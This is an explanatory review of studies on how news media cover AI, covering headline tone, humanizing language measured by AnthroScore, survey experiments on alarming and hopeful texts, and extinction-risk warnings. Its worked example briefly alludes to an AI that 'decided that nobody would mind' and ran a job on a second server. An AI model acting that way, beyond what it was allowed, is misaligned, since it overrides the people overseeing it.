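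The average score rose by 10.6 percent after ChatGPT's release. It rose by 61.4 percent in the regional newspapers, which started from a lower level, and fell by 6.8 percent in the national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI rushed to cover it. The regional Münchner Merkur published 37.6 times as many headlines about AI in the second half of the year as in the first, so its earlier average rests on very few headlines.

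The index may also be a poor measure of anxiety. A headline scores higher if it is easy to read, and the features are only loosely related to one another (a reliability of 0.587, where 1 would be perfect). No readers reported how anxious the headlines made them.

Analyzing headlines rather than full articles probably makes coverage look more dramatic, because editors write headlines to attract clicks. A headline such as "Will AI take your job?" could run above an interview with an economist who says no. But an alarming article can also have a bland headline.

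Tone also varies by subject. In Piper and Pearman's North American articles, stories about politics were the most negative, and those about law, media and entertainment also leaned negative. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. A corpus with many business stories will therefore look more positive than one with many political stories, even if both come from the same newspaper. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about the societal and economic impacts of generative AI, which could be good or bad.

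*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the positive subjects more closely. It covers 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and social media posts about language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The 2,254 news articles were neutral in tone on average, but significantly more negative than the other material because YouTube and TikTok videos were so enthusiastic.

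Researchers also get different results if they count harms instead of rating tone. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarize every negative impact of AI in 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It found at least one negative impact in 16,312 articles, or 38 percent. Of those articles, 50.6 percent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination.

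Existential risks, which include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles that reported harms, or less than 3 percent of the whole corpus. They were somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). These figures are rough because paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from retrieving most of the articles they had identified, and GPT-4o often put a harm in a different category from the one human coders had chosen. Still, AI news up to 2024 was rarely about the end of humanity, and a typical worrying article was about jobs, fakes or privacy.

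### How AnthroScore measures humanizing language

Researchers who want to count anthropomorphic descriptions could search for words such as "thinks" and "wants", but they would have to list every such word in advance. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, proposed an automatic measure that needs no list. It relies on English pronouns, since writers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". The procedure has four steps:

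1. Find every sentence that mentions the system, and replace the mention with a blank.
2. Have a language model that predicts missing words estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill the blank. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, and separately those of the non-human ones.
3. Divide the human total by the non-human total and take the natural logarithm. This is the sentence's score.
4. Average the scores of all the sentences.

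In symbols, the score of one sentence is

A = ln(P_human / P_non-human).

A score of 0 means human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as non-human ones. Negative scores mean non-human pronouns are more likely.

Here are two sentences about the server incident, with invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Score |
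|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) decided that nobody would mind. | 0.60 | 0.20 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| (blank) ran a data-cleaning job on a second server. | 0.03 | 0.60 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |

In the first sentence, a human pronoun is three times as likely as a non-human one, which gives a score of 1.10. In the second, a non-human pronoun is twenty times as likely as a human one, which gives −3.00. (The remaining probability goes to other words, such as "everyone" or "engineers".) An article containing only these two sentences would score the average, −0.95, and count as non-human overall, even though one of the sentences gives the model a human attitude.

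To test the measure, two of the researchers labeled 400 sentences as humanizing or not without seeing the scores. The sentences they labeled as humanizing were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. However, AnthroScore measures how a sentence treats the system grammatically, not what the writer believes. One high-scoring example in the paper, which begins "Large language models don't actually think", warns against humanizing the technology but still reads as if it were about a person.

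Cheng and colleagues applied AnthroScore to the abstracts of about 600,000 research papers in computer science and statistics, and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cite such papers. The news text was more humanizing than the abstracts in each of the ten largest research fields. The abstracts became more humanizing between 2007 and 2023, but the researchers found no significant trend in the news. The comparison is with research writing, which is unusually dry. It is also weak evidence about political or business coverage of AI, most of which doesn't cite papers.

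Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that much of the humanizing language in AI news comes from research papers and company press releases. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a simplified version of AnthroScore and found at least one humanizing sentence in 34 percent of research abstracts in January 2023 and 40 percent in December 2024.

### How common humanizing wording is in the news

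Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith studied the mental verbs, such as "learns", that news writers use with "AI" and "ChatGPT". They were testing whether journalists routinely describe AI as a thinking being, as critics often imply. Their paper, *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *Technical Communication Quarterly* in November 2025. According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even writers who used a verb like "learns" were not always treating the technology as a person. For example, "the system learns from new data" may simply be the ordinary technical way to describe an update.

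Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, provide figures that support this. They began with 18,032 English-language articles about AI, which 15 outlets in several world regions published between 2022 and 2024, and narrowed them down:

- 1,631 articles focused on large language models;
- 742 of those presented the model as an agent that does things;
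- 144 described it as having a mind, for instance as thinking or knowing.

Humanizing language can seem common or rare depending on the measure. Of the articles about language models, 45.5 percent presented them as agents, but only 8.8 percent used mental language. Those 144 articles were 0.8 percent of the whole corpus. Nguyen and Wischnewski found no articles that attributed feelings to the models.

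The use of mental language differed significantly between outlets but not between regions. It was relatively common in The New York Times, for example. Writers also used it for different purposes, which a count of humanizing words doesn't distinguish. Some repeated company claims uncritically, some used it as conventional shorthand, and some used it to attack the technology, as when they called chatbots "bullshitters".

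Ryazanov and colleagues found humanizing language in a similarly small share of sentences. They looked for sentences in which AI thinks, knows or speaks, and found 190 in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,011 in the six months after. Their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent. The researchers had expected chatbots to change the language, and phrases such as "AI said" did become more common. But more than a fifth of the humanizing sentences from before the release came from a type of story that had faded by 2023, in which an image generator shows what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

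The two coders often disagreed about how humanizing a sentence was, agreeing on 65 percent of sentences from before the launch and 59.5 percent from after it. The coder with a computer science background tended to see established technical terms where the coder from the social sciences saw human qualities, so any exact percentage for humanizing language depends partly on who does the coding.

Humanizing language about AI is more common on social media than in the news. In a master's thesis, *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, de Haan (2025) compared 23,000 news articles with 3.4 million tweets from 2020 to 2024 and found markedly more humanizing language in the tweets. Zhou and colleagues applied AnthroScore to their health material and found that most descriptions in every medium were non-human. The most strongly humanizing descriptions were on TikTok and Reddit, where people wrote, for example,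 that a chatbot cared about them.

### From articles to readers

Content analyses give equal weight to a front-page story that millions saw and a report that almost nobody opened, so they don't measure what people actually read. Exposure also depends on how much AI news a person sees in total. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that after ChatGPT, someone who read only about AI became less likely to come across humanizing language, because its share of AI coverage fell, while someone who read general news became much more likely to, because there were so many more stories about AI.

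Readers also don't simply adopt the tone of the news. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a 2023 Latin American index in which 42 percent of digital news coverage was optimistic about AI and 13 percent was pessimistic. On social media, 23 percent of opinions were optimistic and 31 percent were pessimistic. People who post about AI may not be typical readers, but if coverage determined opinion, the figures should be closer. Even when tone and opinion change together, the coverage may have changed readers' minds, editors may have followed their readers, or editors and readers may have reacted to the same events.

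According to SciTechDaily, Aune and her colleagues suggest that future research should examine whether humanizing language, even when infrequent, has an outsized influence on how people think about AI. A reader might remember one vivid sentence about a model that "decided nobody would mind" longer than fifty sentences about software. Researchers could settle this with a survey experiment, but not by counting more articles.

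## Do alarming and hopeful articles change support for regulation?

In several survey experiments, alarming texts about AI usually raised readers' support for regulation slightly, while hopeful texts lowered it by less or not at all. Both kinds changed what readers believed about AI far more than they changed support for regulation.

### Single sentences and film villains

Researchers at the University of Delaware ran an early experiment of this kind, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence about dangers, disrupted lives and the possible "end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read only the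 definition.

The researchers created a 0-to-4 index from respondents' opinions on developing AI, publicly funding it and banning it, with higher scores more favorable to AI. The control group averaged 2.50. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one, which warned about the end of humanity, and 2.55 after both. Neither sentence alone had a statistically significant effect, but the difference between the hopeful and alarming groups was significant.

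Respondents also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: an Amazon speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, two household robots, or the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no difference on average, but their effect depended on the sentence shown with them. Support was lowest (2.22) when people read the alarming sentence and saw the killer machines, and highest (2.70) when they read the hopeful sentence and saw the speaker and logo. These are the lowest and highest of sixteen combinations, so chance probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

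This experiment is weak evidence about regulation. The researchers asked about only one government restriction, a ban, and their index combines that answer with opinions on research funding. The control group's text was also not quite neutral, since the definition that everyone read mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". The researchers suggested that full news stories might have stronger effects than single sentences.

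### What full articles do

In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) had people read longer texts, mock news articles of about 400 words that were either positive or negative about AI, and answer questions on seven-point scales. The negative article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the positive article did not lower it. Beliefs about AI changed more, becoming 0.80 points less favorable after the negative article and 0.40 points more favorable after the positive one.

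The estimate of 0.21 has a problem, however. Palm and colleagues dropped people who had read too fast, but only from the groups that read an article. Suppose that one person in five rushes through any survey, that these people average 4.5 on regulation whatever they read, and that everyone else averages 5.2. The control group, which keeps its rushers, would average 5.06. An article group without its rushers would average 5.20, so the article would seem to have raised support by 0.14 points even if it had no effect at all. (These numbers are invented, and the bias could also run the other way.)

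This bias would affect both article groups in roughly the same way, so it cannot easily explain why the negative article led to more support for regulation than the positive one. But it could have hidden a small drop in support caused by the positive article, which makes the finding that good news leaves support unchanged less certain.

The negative article combined several harms, so nobody can tell which persuaded readers. The published text also gives the same coefficients for two different outcomes, probably because of a copying error, so anyone quoting either result should check the supplement first.

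In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited 2,142 Americans through the survey platform Prolific. Most were given a paragraph about AI and energy, while a control group read nothing. The positive paragraph was about AI reducing energy use in buildings, by about 8 percent by 2050 and by much more if governments also adopted efficiency policies and cleaner power. The negative paragraph was about AI's own energy use, with the example that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland.

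All the answers discussed here are on scales from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5 when asked whether AI would affect the environment negatively or positively. The positive paragraph raised that average by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It was 41.7 in the control group, 5.4 points higher after the negative paragraph and 4.2 points lower after the positive one.

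Neither change in support for regulation is firmly established. Brodeur and colleagues preregistered one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. On those tests, the increase is significant (p = 0.027) but the decrease is not (p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract reports both. Under the more common two-sided test, the increase also narrowly misses the 5 percent threshold. The two groups of readers differed by 9.7 points (p < 0.001), so the paragraphs clearly led to different opinions about regulation, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from each paragraph.

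Brodeur and colleagues handled careless respondents better than Palm and colleagues did, because they removed the fastest 5 percent of every group, including the control group. They had also planned to remove anyone who, at the end, could not name the study's two topics, AI and the environment. But people in the control group, who had read nothing about the environment, were more likely to choose employment instead, so applying the rule strictly would have removed different kinds of people from different groups. The researchers relaxed the rule and reported the results both ways, and the estimates for regulation barely changed.

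The experiment also varied the source. Half of the paragraphs cited a scientist or scientific study, and half cited a news article. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled refrigerator. This was a mild test, though, because the two versions differed by a few words and reported the same research findings. A reader who distrusts journalists might well react differently to an article from a newspaper they dislike.

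### Wanting action and choosing a policy

The largest experiment used political statements instead of news. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read three paragraphs by an invented politician about automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician expected new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, he or she expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

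Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64 percent said they should. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. All three effects were statistically significant, and the results were similar in the three countries.

These estimates are more precise than those from the article experiments, but they apply to people who read more closely than most newspaper readers do. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue the survey, and they could reread it. The question is also ambiguous. Subsidizing AI companies is a form of intervention too, so someone convinced by the optimistic politician could reasonably answer yes.

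The effect of tone was much less clear when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, and by similar amounts (the evidence for this is borderline). The same was true of redistribution and education policies. However, people favored a tax on robots more after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. Support for tax credits for innovation rose by 3.3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.6 after the balanced one.

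Any reminder of AI might make people slightly more likely to want rules, and researchers cannot rule this out with a control group that reads nothing. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko instead compared a placebo group with people who read news about how technology will affect either routine or white-collar jobs.

Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Some had become more eager for politicians to act before they read about the petitions, but this did not make them more willing to sign. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points from about 45 percent. Only about 3 percent of the sample actually signed on the website, and the researchers could not match those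 signatures to the statements people had read.

The statements mostly affected people who already held the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic one increased concern about job losses mainly among optimists. The one-sided texts seem to have brought the two groups' views closer together, at least during the survey.

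### Opinions of the technology itself

Other experiments measured only what people thought of a technology. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the German study of factory robots, tested whether framing changes people's ratings of risk and benefit or the way they combine them. Its articles covered jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. Participants also judged the robots' overall value, which averaged 60.0 percent of the scale after a positive article and 56.8 percent after a negative one.

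Framing changed the ratings, and it also seems to have changed how people weighed risk against benefit, although the evidence for this is thinner (p = 0.023). For each group, the researchers fitted an equation to predict people's judgments of overall value from their ratings of risk and benefit. The two ratings contributed independently after positive articles, but after negative ones the importance of one depended on the level of the other. The researchers concluded that bad news turns risk into a "dealbreaker" that benefits can't offset.

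Their numbers suggest the reverse. The variable labeled as risk appears to be a safety score, as its averages already indicated. If S is perceived safety and B is perceived benefit, both from 0 to 1, the equation for people who read a negative article is

value = −0.09 + 0.69 S + 0.63 B − 0.32 S × B.

With that group's averages for S (0.558) and B (0.628), the equation gives 0.57, which matches the value people reported. The paper prints a minus sign before the 0.69, but that would make the predicted value negative, which is impossible on this scale. In the corrected equation, moving from no benefit to the greatest possible benefit adds 0.63 to the value for someone who thinks the robots are completely unsafe, but only 0.31 for someone who thinks they are completely safe. So after bad news, benefits apparently mattered more to people who thought the robots were less safe.

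The study had no control group and did not ask whether people wanted new rules for robots.

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of real Twitter posts about AI image generators. In December 2022, the study showed each of 1,035 Americans one of four posts or none. It measured support for AI art on an index from 0 to 4, with questions such as whether AI images can be real art and whether they should compete with human work. A software founder's post calling AI art "real art" raised support by 0.23 points. A post by an artist who was "extremely concerned" lowered it by 0.28. A CNN headline about artists who were "furious" that companies had used their work to train AI lowered it by 0.16, which was not quite significant. A New York Times post giving both sides had no clear effect.

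Responses to the concerned and furious posts differed by only 0.12 points, well within what chance could produce, so they don't show whether fear and anger have different effects, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts. The posts also had different authors, pictures and facts. Brewer and colleagues chose real posts to make the experiment realistic, and acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell which feature of a post influenced people.

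### How large are the effects?

The experiments used scales of different lengths, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a seven-point scale has a range of six points, so a change of 0.21 points is 3.5 percent. Effects are relative to a control group unless the table notes otherwise.

| Experiment | Outcome | Alarming text | Hopeful text |
|---|---|---|---|
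| Palm and colleagues | Support for federal regulation | +3.5 | No reduction |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for stricter environmental regulation | +2.7* | −2.1* |
| Battiston and colleagues | Politicians should intervene | +6.7 | −2.6 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling | −3.1 | +7.7 |
| Palm and colleagues | Favorable beliefs about AI | −13.3 | +6.7 |
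| Brodeur and colleagues | Belief that AI helps the environment | −14.7 | +10.3 |
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | Support for AI | −2.3* | +2.3* |
| Brewer and colleagues | Support for AI art | −7.0 (concerned post) | +5.8 |
| *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions* | Overall value of factory robots | 3.2 lower than after hopeful text | No control group |

*Not significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test.

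The figures for Battiston and colleagues are not strictly comparable with the rest, because a yes-or-no question detects only people who change sides, while a longer scale also detects those who become slightly more or less sure.

In the two experiments that measured both outcomes, the alarming text changed beliefs roughly four to five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This may be partly because the belief questions were close to the subject of the text. Brodeur and colleagues also asked readers, but not the control group, what effect AI has on the environment "according to the text" before asking what they believed themselves. Some readers may have repeated the answer they had just given. To favor a new regulation, a reader also has to decide that the problem calls for a rule.

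### Why alarming texts often do more

The negative texts had the larger effect on beliefs in both experiments, which fits the common explanation that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. However, Brodeur and colleagues' negative paragraph was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, while the positive one was mainly about buildings. The broader text might have had the larger effect on a question about AI in general even if people weighed losses and gains equally.

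The positive paragraph raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the negative one lowered it by only 6.3, so sensitivity to losses doesn't explain the results for subsidies either. The positive paragraph also made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, refrigerators and washing machines. The negative one had no clear effect on any of these preferences.

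A simpler explanation that fits both patterns is that people change their view of a policy when a text gives them a reason to. A technology's harms are a reason to regulate it, while its benefits are a reason to subsidize it but not much of a reason to leave it unregulated. Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still want the government to test it, just as most people who value medicines want the government to test them.

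Good and bad news about AI may not cancel out in their effect on support for regulation. In the experiments on AI art and on support for AI, texts that presented both sides had no clear effect on opinions of the technology. But the balanced political statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, more than half the increase produced by the pessimistic one. Its readers had heard about a harm, and learning about benefits too did not remove the reason to act. However, the statement also promised new policies, which may have made intervention seem more sensible.

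### Emotion or information

None of these results shows that fear made readers support regulation, since a calm reader who believed the same claims might support it too.

Some of the evidence suggests that information matters more than emotional tone. The negative paragraph about energy was fairly dry, with figures in terawatt-hours and comparisons with the Netherlands and Sweden, but it changed beliefs about AI and the environment by about half a standard deviation. The film villains were meant to be menacing and contained almost no information, and on their own they changed nothing. However, the researchers did not check whether anyone found the villains frightening, and some people may have associated them with entertainment. People had evidently taken in the argument of the pessimistic political statement, whatever they felt about it, because the share who mentioned job losses when explaining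 their view of government intervention rose by 12.1 percentage points.

Other results look more like the affect heuristic, in which a general feeling about AI influences every judgment of it. The negative paragraph about energy lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, although it discussed only electricity and emissions. The positive paragraph about buildings made people without a paid chatbot subscription more likely to say they would buy one. A general liking or dislike of AI would explain both results. But a reader who worries about climate change could also have reasoned that higher emissions would harm humanity.

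In the factory robot study, readers recognized the articles' emotional tone, but it had little effect on their opinion of the robots. They rated the negative articles as much more frightening and cold-hearted than the positive ones, yet their judgments of the robots' value differed by only 3.2 percent of the scale.

A better test would compare a fearful article with a calm one that makes the same claims. If both groups of readers believed the same facts and gave the same answers on regulation, even though one group was more afraid, the information in alarming news would explain its effects better than the emotion does. If the fearful article raised support for regulation more, emotion would be a much more plausible explanation.

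## What do extinction warnings do, and does their tone matter?

The most alarming stories about AI are existential-risk narratives, which center on human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They were rare in AI news up to 2024 but have caused a disproportionate amount of argument. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings harmfully draw concern away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis.

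### The distraction hypothesis

*Nature* made the critics' case in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The paper *AI and the falling sky* also makes the critics' case, and adds that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public discussion of AI ethics.

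Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated these complaints as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives who favor self-regulation dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

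Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. They argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that technology executives were already powerful before anyone asked them about extinction. Politicians also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The researchers accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may be urgent for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about extinction.

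These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had talked about extinction, which is what the hypothesis is about. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.)

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to *Nature*, starts from the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price's rough benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk of human extinction should be no higher. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction was 5 percent. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high,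 the real risk would still be 500 times Price's limit.

Price concludes that governments should deal with both kinds of risk. This is a good reason not to dismiss warnings of extinction, but it does not settle the dispute over whether they distract from other risks. Warnings about a risk that deserves attention can still draw attention away from others, and Price acknowledges that time and money are limited.

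The hypothesis contains two claims, one about what the public worries about and one about what institutions do. Experiments can test the first much more easily.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

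Each participant saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in a similar style.

The researchers also changed their questions between studies. In Study 1, they asked how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realized that answers to this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

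The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer, relative to the control group:

| Question | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
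| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Significant at the 5 percent level after correction for multiple tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 6 to 7 percent of the five-point scale's range. The effect was smaller on the ten-point scale, about 3 percent, and was no longer statistically significant after the correction. The article gives regression results for existential risk only on the capability question, which its authors had come to distrust, so it is less clear whether the headlines made a catastrophe seem more probable, more serious or both.

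Only one rating of immediate harms was lower among people who read about extinction, though all the ratings should be lower if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms. In Study 2, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). They also rated those harms as 0.36 points more likely, though the evidence for that is weaker.

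This combination makes some sense. After five headlines about the end of humanity, a biased hiring program may seem less serious, even to someone who has become more suspicious of AI in general. If so, critics are right about one part of concern. But the drop did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every harm instead of one chosen at random. The published figures for that study imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

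Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

That conclusion is reasonable for what individual readers worry about. However, reading five headlines once is little exposure, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Study 2 also measured support for AI governance, but that result appears only in the appendix, and the main article discusses only concern. The finding that extinction warnings raise concern about catastrophe therefore cannot be cited as evidence that they raise support for regulation.

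The experiments also don't test the institutional claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanizing AI, points out that extinction warnings could still affect funding, official agendas and whose expertise counts, even if they don't distract individual readers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has said he was wrong about both claims. He thinks groups that campaign on present harms and groups that campaign on catastrophic ones have often benefited from each other, despite their reluctance to work together.

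Longer and more personal warnings may have much larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. But the study had no control group, and an audience with a median estimate of 50 percent before the event is not typical. Some attendees may also have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted.

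### Fearful and hopeful versions of the same warning

Hoes and Gilardi kept the style of their headlines similar, so their experiments cannot show whether the tone of a warning matters. A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford tested the effect of tone by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

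The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). After reading the fearful article, 9 percent chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Feelings of fear seem to explain most of the effect. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which apparently reduced its effect.

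The results for regulation were different. Participants said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would fail to detect a true difference of less than 0.16 standard deviations more than half the time. In earlier experiments, most effects of alarming articles on support for regulation were about that small, so the hopeful article may raise support more than the others even though this experiment could not confirm it.

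The hopeful article won at least as much support for regulation while frightening people less. Readers who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, so if only fear mattered, the hopeful article should have won the least support. It seems to have made up the difference because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Fear-appeal theory also predicts that confidence in the remedy helps. But the experiment didn't randomly assign fear or confidence in regulation, so people's existing trust in government could explain part of this pattern.

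The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for the pause rose with readers' fear and fell with their hope. A reader who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has a reason to want that work written into rules, but less reason to want development paused while it continues. Campaigners for a pause might therefore need articles with a different tone from those that help campaigners for a regulator.

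The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more inclined to read about AI risk and to talk about it with others.

This is one small study, and its author acknowledges testing many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful article contained information that the fearful one left out, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of emotion from those of information either.

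### Do nearby harms mobilize people better?

People can believe that AI might kill everyone without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not rank AI that highly.

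Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should therefore talk about harms closer to home. They offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend their existing beliefs when confronted with one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic.
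- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Losing a job or worrying about a child is much easier to imagine than human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even when prominent scientists issued warnings. In August 2025, after news coverage linked a 16-year-old's suicide to a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply.

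Their main evidence is a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

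This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other, and without a control group it can't show how persuasive each one is compared with no message. In an invented example, a woman has a 20 percent chance of signing a petition if she reads nothing. A message about jobs would raise it to 60 percent, one about children to 55, one about weapons to 50 and one about extinction to 45. She would pick the extinction message as the weakest of the four every time, although it more than doubled her chance of signing. Similarly, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, which doesn't show how worried the other 97 percent were about it.

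The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote a handful of messages. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, and a weak sentence could have done the same to existential risk. The abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but the results section shows it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

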